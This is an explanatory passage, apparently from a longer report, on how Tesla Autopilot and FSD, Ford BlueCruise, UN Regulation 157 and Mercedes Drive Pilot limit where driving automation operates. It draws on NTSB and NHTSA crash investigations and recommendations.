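On 7 May 2016, a driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. The highway was outside the conditions that Tesla had stated for Autopilot, whereas the freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars entered were inside Waymo's approved ODD. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the highway, and the Tesla hit its trailer at 74 mph and went underneath. The impact sheared off the Tesla's roof and killed its driver.

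Tesla had written in the owner's manual that the steering feature was for "highways and limited-access roads" and, on another page, for highways with entry and exit ramps. US Highway 27A has four lanes and an unpaved median, but side roads join it directly, so traffic can cross it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which Tesla's software enforced, from "soft" ones, which Tesla only recommended to drivers.

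| Condition | Tesla's advice in the manual | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Highways and limited-access roads | Allowed steering wherever it detected lane markings |
| Weather and bends | Mainly dry, straight roads | Warned drivers sooner on sharp bends, with no weather check that NTSB mentions |
| Hands | On the wheel at all times | First warned the driver after one to five minutes, at speeds above 45 mph |

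The software classified roads, but it used the classification to set a maximum cruise-control speed. It treated Highway 27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the driver set the cruise control to 90 mph there, 25 mph over the limit. The car had satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs, so the NTSB concluded that driving systems like this one could determine whether a road was suitable for their use.

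Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla had not designed it to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, and it did not slow the car. The driver didn't brake either, although NTSB found that he could have seen the lorry in time to prevent the crash. NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

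Christopher Hart, a board member, added that Highway 27A is arguably a highway, so even a careful reader of the manual might have used Autopilot there. He also pointed out that very few owners read the manual.

Tesla updated the software that September. Warnings came sooner, their timing now depended partly on the type of road, and a driver who ignored too many lost the steering feature for up to an hour. Drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

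### Two more crashes and two recommendations

On 1 March 2019, a very similar crash killed a Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida. His Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph when a lorry pulled out of a farm's access road and crossed in front of it. Neither he nor Autopilot braked, and the trailer again sheared off the roof. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its design conditions as a contributing factor.

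A limit based on road type would probably have prevented both drivers from using Autopilot where they crashed, but it would not have helped in Mountain View, California, where a Model X crashed on a freeway on 23 March 2018. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved triangle before an exit, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on his phone. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations, the driver's distraction and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention. Ford restricts its hands-free system to approved roads, but NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes deaths on those roads too.

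After the Williston crash, NTSB made two recommendations about enforcing the ODD. The replies in the table come from *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), testimony to the US Senate by NTSB's then chairman.

| | H-17-41 | H-17-38 |
|---|---|---|
| **Addressed to** | Tesla and five other carmakers | NHTSA |
| **Request** | Build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Develop a way to verify that carmakers have done so |
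| **Reply** | Five companies described steps they were taking, and Tesla said such limits did not apply | NHTSA had no plans for such a method and would act if it found a defect |

In 2019, NTSB rated NHTSA's reply to H-17-38 "Open—Unacceptable Response". Sumwalt called NHTSA's approach reactive and misguided. NTSB also found that NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

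Both recommendations are probably still open. In letters sent in April 2026, NTSB (2026) closed five other recommendations on Level 2 systems, but not these two. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists no closing date for H-17-38 and apparently none for H-17-41, although the list is not fully up to date.

### Tesla's reply that the driver chooses the conditions

Tesla answered H-17-41 during the Mountain View investigation. According to Sumwalt, the company said that operational design limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. Tesla apparently never replied formally. In October 2021, NTSB's next chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not officially responded (Transport Topics, *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*). Her letter urged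 him to limit where Autopilot could operate (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, 2021).

SAE's definitions partly support Tesla's position, because they give a Level 2 system an ODD but leave the supervising driver to judge whether conditions suit it. A driver can also consider things that a road classification leaves out, such as a cyclist ahead or a junction closed for the day. If drivers always watched the road, Autopilot's failure to recognise a crossing lorry would rarely matter, because the driver would brake.

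The argument therefore depends on how well drivers supervise. Suppose a car meets h hazards per 10,000 miles that its system cannot handle, and the driver is not watching for a fraction q of them. The number that nobody handles is h × q. With invented figures of 1 hazard on freeways, 10 on highways with cross traffic and a q of 5%, the results are:

- freeways: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 per 10,000 miles
- highways with cross traffic: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per 10,000 miles

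Blocking the system on highways with cross traffic keeps drivers at the lower figure, even if they are no more attentive. Without a block, q would have to fall to 0.5% on those highways to match that. Tesla's position depends entirely on keeping q low, while the NTSB wanted carmakers to reduce both h and q. In a separate recommendation, the NTSB also asked for better driver monitoring.

The Williston driver's record suggests that q can be high. He had also used Autopilot for almost half an hour on an undivided road before he reached Highway 27A, so he was poor at choosing suitable roads as well as at watching them. But he was one driver, and NTSB selects crashes in which something has gone badly wrong. NHTSA later examined far more crashes.

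### The 2023 recall and the position in 2026

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off the steering, probably by accident | 111 | 0 |
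| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully on or unrelated, or cause unclear | 377 | 15 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 74 mph covers about 165 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop, so many of these drivers could have avoided the crash. In another set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

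One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those at Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

These findings count strongly against relying on drivers alone, but they have two limitations. A driver who brakes in time leaves no crash report, so the figures do not measure how often supervision worked. NHTSA also did not publish how many of the crashes happened outside Autopilot's stated domain, so it is impossible to calculate how many a limit on road types would have prevented. Such a limit would not have prevented a skid on a wet freeway, for instance.

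On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might be insufficient for a feature that needs constant human supervision. In the formula above, the defect was mainly a high q. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring of drivers with a system they could use very freely.

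NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. It is unclear whether the second investigation has ended.

The United States still had no clear federal safety standards for Level 2 systems, according to NTSB vice chair Michael Graham in Fortune (2026). Each carmaker could therefore still decide which limits to enforce. Homendy told reporters that it was unfair to judge Tesla's system as worse because of its high number of reported crashes, since Tesla is much better than other companies at reporting them. But NHTSA had written in 2024 that Tesla's automatic data reporting did not fully explain the difference in crash reports between its cars and other Level 2 systems. NHTSA had also examined the circumstances of the crashes, not just the number of reports.

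In its April letters, NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in new cars with Level 2 systems. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on preventing misuse and on setting maximum speeds. None of the new recommendations explicitly calls for limits on where drivers can use a system, so H-17-41 and H-17-38 remain NTSB's clearest statements on the subject.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

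Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also steers on city streets, so limiting it to the roads it was designed for would exclude much less of its use. Visibility is a more important limit because FSD relies entirely on cameras. Despite its name, the version Tesla sells to private owners is a Level 2 system.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes, in November 2023, was fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines the scope as crashes in reduced visibility in which FSD was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count as reduced visibility, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

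In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced a domain monitor to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The software should recognise the problem and warn the driver early enough for them to take over.

By March 2026, investigators had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and were checking six others for a possible connection, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

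Glare can therefore disable both the driving system and its monitor, because both depend on the same images. A late warning is of little use to the driver. Suppose glare hides a stationary vehicle from the cameras of a car that is 100 metres away and travelling at 60 mph. The car will reach the vehicle in about 3.7 seconds. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm that the image has degraded, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, only 0.2 seconds are left for braking.

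Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA published its findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

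The number of crashes is small for a fleet of this size, and the findings do not include a crash rate. But the true number may be higher, because Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

These crashes reveal a further weakness in Tesla's argument about Level 2. NHTSA wrote that drivers may not know that they are responsible for selecting the ODD. Even drivers who do know can see fog or a low sun, but not how much of the road the cameras have lost. A driver might still see a car ahead after the software has lost it, and would then have no reason to expect a collision. Drivers can therefore select the ODD properly only if the monitor works.

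NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, the latest stage on record. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), up from 2.4 million in the earlier stage. It could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, Transport Topics reports.

### The robotaxi service and its boundaries

When nobody is in a robotaxi's driver's seat, the company must decide the conditions in which it operates. Tesla does this with a geofence in each city. This is consistent with Tesla's reply to the NTSB, because that reply concerned only systems with a responsible driver.

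Tesla sells FSD for use on public roads across the United States. The case for such a general driving system is that software able to interpret any road from camera images should not need tailoring to a particular city. If Tesla's software could already do this, a geofence would add little safety. Yet Tesla has started with a small area in each city for which figures are available.

| Service area | Size | Cars |
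|---|---|---|
| Austin, at launch in 2025 | 20 square miles | Not given |
| Austin, April 2026 | About 245 square miles | Not given |
| Houston, April 2026 | About 25 square miles | 2 |
| Dallas, April 2026 | About the same as Houston | Not given |
| Austin without safety monitors, June 2026 | The whole metropolitan area | About 20 |

The Austin and Houston areas for April come from Electrek (2026). The comparison with Dallas and the number of cars in Houston come from Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026), which cites an independent group that tracks the fleet.

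Tesla's Austin service has two boundaries, one for the whole service and another for cars without a human safety monitor. Until June 2026, Tesla kept the cars without monitors to a small part of South Austin, Quartz (2026) reports. In March, there were only four to eight of them, and staff supervised them remotely, according to Electrek (2026). CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) reports that there were 27 in Austin on 13 May but only 20 in early June. The fleet was therefore shrinking around the time Tesla opened the whole metropolitan area to it.

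Tesla took nearly a year to expand the Austin service from 20 to 245 square miles, and then began in Houston with about 25. If experience in Austin transferred completely, Tesla could have opened much more of Houston at once, so the small start suggests that it still wants to check its software on local roads. There could also be practical reasons, since two cars could not serve a whole city and staff have to be able to reach a car that gets stuck. A geofence alone is therefore weak evidence against the general approach. A better test would compare the error rate in a new city with the rate in Austin, using the same software and no local preparation.

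Keeping the fleet small also limits how many unfamiliar events the cars meet, perhaps more effectively than restricting the map. Suppose each car drives 150 miles a day and meets 7.3 unfamiliar events per 100,000 miles, the invented all-weather rate used earlier. Twenty cars would then meet about one every five days, and staff could examine each in detail, while 2,000 cars would meet about 22 a day. Opening all of Austin to 20 cars exposes them to more kinds of road, but a fault revealed by the new roads can affect only a few vehicles before somebody notices.

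Tesla announced the Dallas and Houston services with two maps. It did not give a fleet size or price, or say whether anyone would supervise the cars. The maps do not show what rain, fog or glare would lead Tesla to stop the service. If the robotaxis use the same degradation detector as private cars, a late warning would be more serious with nobody in the driving seat. The car would have to stop by itself, using the cameras that had just failed, unless remote staff noticed the problem first.

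## Ford BlueCruise: fatal crashes on approved roads

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on approved highways, a kind of road limit that Tesla did not build into Autopilot. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so drivers must still supervise it throughout. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on approved highways, eight days apart, and three people died.

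### How the road limit works

BlueCruise has two modes, only one of which is limited to certain types of road. The figures below are for the 2022 Mach-E, the model involved in both crashes.

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of road** | "Blue Zones" only | Any |
| **Check on the driver** | Camera that tracks the driver's gaze | The same camera, and a sensor for hands on the wheel |
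| **Top cruising speed** | 80 mph | 113 mph |

A Blue Zone is a stretch of highway that has entry and exit ramps and that a supplier has mapped in detail. It must also meet Ford's limits on lane width and the sharpness of bends. The trade outlet CBT News reports that BlueCruise works on 97% of the US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals.

According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the edge of a Blue Zone is a geofence, which the car detects by checking its satellite position against the map. Hands-free mode also requires the car to be in the middle of its lane, with visible markings on both sides, and the driver to be looking ahead, which the system checks with cameras. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-required mode.

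The NTSB called the geofence beneficial because it does not rely on drivers to follow a manual. But the geofence limits only where drivers may take their hands off the wheel. BlueCruise can still steer in hands-required mode on roads with cross traffic, like those where the Tesla drivers died in Florida.

### Two crashes inside the limit

The NTSB confirmed that both cars were in Blue Zones and in hands-free mode.

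| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| **Date and time** | 24 February 2024, 9:48 pm | 3 March 2024, 3:16 am |
| **Road** | Interstate 10, centre lane | Interstate 95, left lane, in a work zone |
| **Speed limit** | 70 mph | 45 mph, reduced from 55 |
| **Speed at impact** | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| **Evidence of hands-free mode** | Data the car sent to Ford during the trip | The car's BlueCruise recorder |
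| **Braking or swerving before impact** | None | None |
| **Deaths** | Driver of the stationary car | Drivers of the two stationary cars |

The evidence from San Antonio is less direct because the BlueCruise recorder failed to save data from the crash. Data sent to Ford show that the car was in hands-free mode eight seconds before impact. A second recorder, which saves data only when BlueCruise is on, recorded the last five seconds before impact.

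In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane for unknown reasons. Its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the state's legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing outside and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and concluded that she was probably using her phone.

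The work zone had narrower lanes and a lower speed limit, but hands-free mode remained available because the lanes were still wide enough for a Blue Zone. A lower speed limit alone does not restrict hands-free mode, although a lane closure usually does. As with Waymo's approval to drive on freeways, the category of road stayed the same when the work began.

### Why a stopped car is hard to detect at highway speed

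Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, which, like a stopped car, don't move. The faster a car travels, the farther ahead its software must determine whether an echo comes from the car's lane. If the car brakes for a bridge by mistake at 70 mph, the car behind may hit it.

Stopped vehicles are also rare compared with roadside structures. Suppose a car passes one sign or bridge every mile and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles. If its software misclassifies one structure in 10,000 as a vehicle, the car will brake falsely ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets.

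Ford avoided these false alarms by making its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph and NHTSA at 62 mph, and both cars were going faster than 65 mph. The rule applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving, so the cruise control can still respond to a car ahead that brakes to a stop. The owner's manual did not mention the threshold.

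The hands-free domain therefore included speeds of about 65 to 80 mph, at which the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car even if the sensors detected one. Only the driver or automatic emergency braking could then slow the vehicle, and emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when the camera and radar together give high confidence of a hazard.

In the Philadelphia crash, recorder data show that this second system's sensors were tracking a moving car two seconds before impact, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The sensors then registered nothing ahead for more than a second. They detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

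Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The American and European test programmes of the time did not cover these conditions, since they tested automatic braking for stopped vehicles at no more than about 50 mph.

From September 2029, a new federal standard will require automatic braking on most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, but even that could save lives. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

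### What the NTSB blamed

NTSB separates the probable cause of each crash from contributing factors. It also lists design deficiencies that it did not include in either.

| Factor | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Driver distraction | Probable cause (navigation screen) | Probable cause (probably a phone) |
| Ford driver's alcohol use | Ruled out | Probable cause |
| Overreliance on BlueCruise | Probable cause | Probable cause |
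| Failure to detect the stationary vehicle | Contributing factor | Occurred, but not listed as a cause |
| Excessive speed | Not listed as a cause | Contributing factor |
| Poor integration of speed control | Not listed as a cause | Contributing factor |
| Weak driver monitoring | Design deficiency | Design deficiency |
| Option to turn off automatic braking | Design deficiency, but braking was on | Design deficiency, but braking was on |

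Ford also sold Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which follows the posted speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it. Drivers could set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In the Philadelphia crash, it would have allowed at most 65 mph, but the car was traveling at about 72 mph, so NTSB inferred that the feature was off. The lack of a requirement to use it therefore mattered more in this crash than the 20 mph tolerance.

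Requiring the feature without reducing the tolerance would have helped only a little. NTSB calculated that a driver approaching the Elantra had a clear view over at least 524 feet (160 metres) if no other vehicle was in the way. The table below shows how long a driver would have had to notice the Elantra and start braking in time to stop, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s².

| Speed | What would produce it | Time before braking must start |
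|---|---|---|
| 72 mph | The driver's actual setting | 2.7 seconds |
| 65 mph | Speed-limit control with the maximum tolerance | 3.4 seconds |
| 45 mph | Speed-limit control with no tolerance | 6.5 seconds |

The swerving car hid the Elantra for part of this time, so the real margins were smaller. According to the NTSB, at 45 mph the automatic systems would also have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or make the crash less severe.

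### How the driver monitoring failed

BlueCruise gave its first distraction alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore spend about 96% of the time looking at a screen without setting off an alert.

The San Antonio driver came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout.

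In the Philadelphia crash, the camera sat on the steering column and could not see a phone held above it. The driver appeared to be looking through the windscreen. NTSB investigators later put another person in the same position in a stationary Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone. The system classified him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The system must respond when the driver looks away for three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the total. The system must also detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone near the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, which would have exceeded the ten-second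 limit.

More alerts might not have saved the Honda's driver, however. The Ford driver had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and looked back at the screen after the second. The Philadelphia driver had received one 26 seconds before her crash. Ford did not design its monitoring camera to detect alcohol impairment, so even perfect gaze tracking would not have addressed that problem.

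In the formula used for Autopilot, the geofence lowers h, the rate of hazards the system cannot handle, by excluding cross traffic. It doesn't prevent encounters with stopped cars on a highway, which are harder to handle at higher speeds. It also doesn't change q, the share of hazards the driver misses. Speed and the driver's condition can therefore make the system unsafe even when the location limit works as designed. A Level 2 system needs an attentive driver as much as it needs visible lane markings to operate safely.

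### Recommendation H-26-1 and the responses

In its final report of 31 March 2026, the board asked the US Department of Transportation to write comprehensive guidelines for Level 2 systems. Recommendation H-26-1 includes "setting maximum operational speeds for automation systems based on overall system capabilities" (NTSB, 2026). It also covers using other safety features alongside the automation, keeping drivers engaged, and the risks of complacency and misuse.

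The recommendation does not give a maximum speed. One candidate for BlueCruise would be 65 mph, because its cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above that speed. On Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit is 70 mph, a 65 mph cap could leave hands-free cars travelling more slowly than the surrounding traffic. The cap also would not guarantee that a car stops, because its sensors must still recognise the obstacle.

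A limit could instead vary with conditions, as in ISO's example of a lower top speed in rain. Ford could keep 80 mph for daylight and set lower speeds for darkness and work zones. Lower speeds would make trips longer, but there is little evidence that drivers would lose a safety benefit. NTSB cites an insurance-industry study of Nissan and BMW cars which found that Level 2 systems did not reduce crash rates any further than collision warnings and automatic braking already had.

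Ford received two further recommendations. Under H-26-5, it would improve driver monitoring. Under H-26-6, it would keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and choose speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the road. Both apply to new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road.

Ford replied that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, CBT News reports. Alcohol helps explain the Philadelphia crash, but police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver in San Antonio. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the newest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, but that statement is not among the 20 findings in the board's final report.

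NHTSA began investigating in April 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025. The analysis covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es and four collisions, including the two fatal ones. NHTSA also found complaints from drivers of various Ford models who had to brake hard because the cruise control did not respond to a stopped or slow vehicle.

The count of collisions may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The data its cars sent back did not show whether an airbag had gone off.

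In June 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Ford how BlueCruise responds when a car leaves a Blue Zone, enters an active construction zone, travels too fast for the road or drives in poor light. It also asked for the total distance driven with the system on, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. This request is the agency's latest step on record. It is unclear whether the investigation is still open or whether Ford has changed the system in response to NTSB.

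## Traffic-jam automation under UN Regulation 157: a domain written into law

Ford decided where BlueCruise would work, but for one type of Level 3 system, the law sets some of the limits. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while the person in the driving seat looks at something else. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It requires type approval, which means an authority must test and approve a model before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

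### The limits the regulation fixes

The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. On a motorway, traffic moves that slowly mostly in jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023 and allowed lane changes.

The amended text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) permits the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic. Its introduction adds that the road's design should prevent traffic from cutting across the vehicle's path. That description would rule out using the system on the Florida highway where a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla in 2016.

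For rain, fog and darkness, the regulation gives no figures and requires only that "environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation". The manufacturer declares an ODD within the legal boundaries, which fix the road type and top speed, and proposes weather limits for the approval authority to assess.

Pedestrians sometimes enter roads they are banned from, so the regulation covers them too. When the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a person who crosses in clear view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". It must also have some way to react to a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane.

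### From detection to a stop

When the conditions for using the system no longer hold, the regulation prescribes a sequence:

1. **Detection.** The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. Some are planned, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. Unplanned ones include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.
2. **Takeover request.** For an unplanned event, the system issues the request as soon as it detects the event. It shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on the car's screens. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger.
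3. **Time for the driver.** The system keeps driving for at least ten seconds if the driver does not respond. It may slow down, but it may not normally stop the car during this period.
4. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** The car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for example to the hard shoulder. A slower system may stop in its own lane.

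After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre without waiting the ten seconds. Once the car has stopped, the driver cannot use the system again until they restart the engine.

The system must check that the driver is available, which is a weaker condition than watching the road. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a takeover request. At the slowest pace the rules allow, a driver who fell asleep could travel for 55 seconds before the car began to stop (30 before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the takeover request), or about 2 km at 130 km/h. That delay would be reckless in a Level 2 car and is tolerable here only if the system can do all the driving in the meantime.

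### How far the car travels in ten seconds

In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The table adds the distance needed to brake to a stop at 4 m/s² and compares the total with the shortest forward detection range the regulation accepts. The middle row uses the top speed of a later German version of Mercedes-Benz's system.

| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Stopping at 4 m/s² | Total, rounded | Minimum detection range |
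|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 520 m | 150 m |

For planned events, such as reaching the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires the system to request that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the request must come at least 520 metres ahead. The required sensor range is less than a third of that distance, but this matters little for planned events because the system can find the end of the permitted road on a map.

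Maps do not show broken-down lorries, so the system has to detect them with its sensors. If the sensors first detect a lorry at 150 metres, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in about 4.2 seconds, well short of the ten seconds the driver has to take over. The system must therefore brake by itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. Ford's cruise control, by contrast, ignored stationary vehicles at high speed and left them largely to the driver.

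The detection ranges assume braking at 5 m/s². At 60 km/h, the car needs 28 metres of its 46-metre detection range to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, for the system to react. At 130 km/h, it needs 130 metres of a 150-metre range, which leaves about half a second. Raising the limit to 130 km/h therefore roughly halved the reaction time, even though the required range more than tripled.

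If fog shortens the detection range, the system must lower its top speed. At 75 metres, for instance, the regulation allows no more than 90 km/h. The system must also check its own sensors, for example by confirming after each start that it has detected something at least as far away as its declared range. This would help catch the kind of dirty lidar that Colwell's health monitors could miss.

When a change in the weather causes the domain exit, the ten seconds of driving take place outside the ODD. For this case, the regulation defines a separate "boundary of functional operation", the physical limits within which the system can still drive, including during a takeover request and the stop that may follow. Manufacturers must therefore make the system work in somewhat worse conditions than those in which drivers can switch it on.

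The regulation is equally exact about a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car is 30 cm over the lane line, the time to collision in seconds is more than:

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking in m/s², and 0.35 seconds allows for delay. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, v is 8.3 and the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 9 metres. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations without a specific rule like this, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

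### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, which made Mercedes-Benz the first carmaker with such an approval in Europe. Drive Pilot went on sale in the US in autumn 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The American version had much tighter limits than those set by the UN rules, which do not apply in the US.

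| Condition | Drive Pilot in the United States | Regulation 157 since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 130 km/h |
| **Roads** | Certain highway sections in California and Nevada | Any road with separated directions and no pedestrians or cyclists |
| **Light and weather** | Clear daylight | No fixed limit |
| **Traffic** | Another vehicle to follow | No requirement |

The speed, road and daylight limits come from TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. EVMagz, a small motoring site, reports that the system also needed a vehicle ahead and that drivers had ten seconds to take over.

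Most of these limits are relatively easy for a car to check. Mercedes's Drive Pilot had cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, as well as a sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road. The vehicle ahead also helps, because a stretch of lane that another car has just driven over is unlikely to have a large object on it. Mercedes has not published how often the system missed a change in conditions.

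Mercedes later raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, still well below the legal maximum. By then, the company's caution and the limits of its sensors restricted the system more than the law did.

### Whether so narrow a domain was worth buying

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class it revised for 2026. The company called the withdrawal temporary and cited middling demand and high production costs, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. S&P Global (2026) expected the revised EQS to lose Drive Pilot too.

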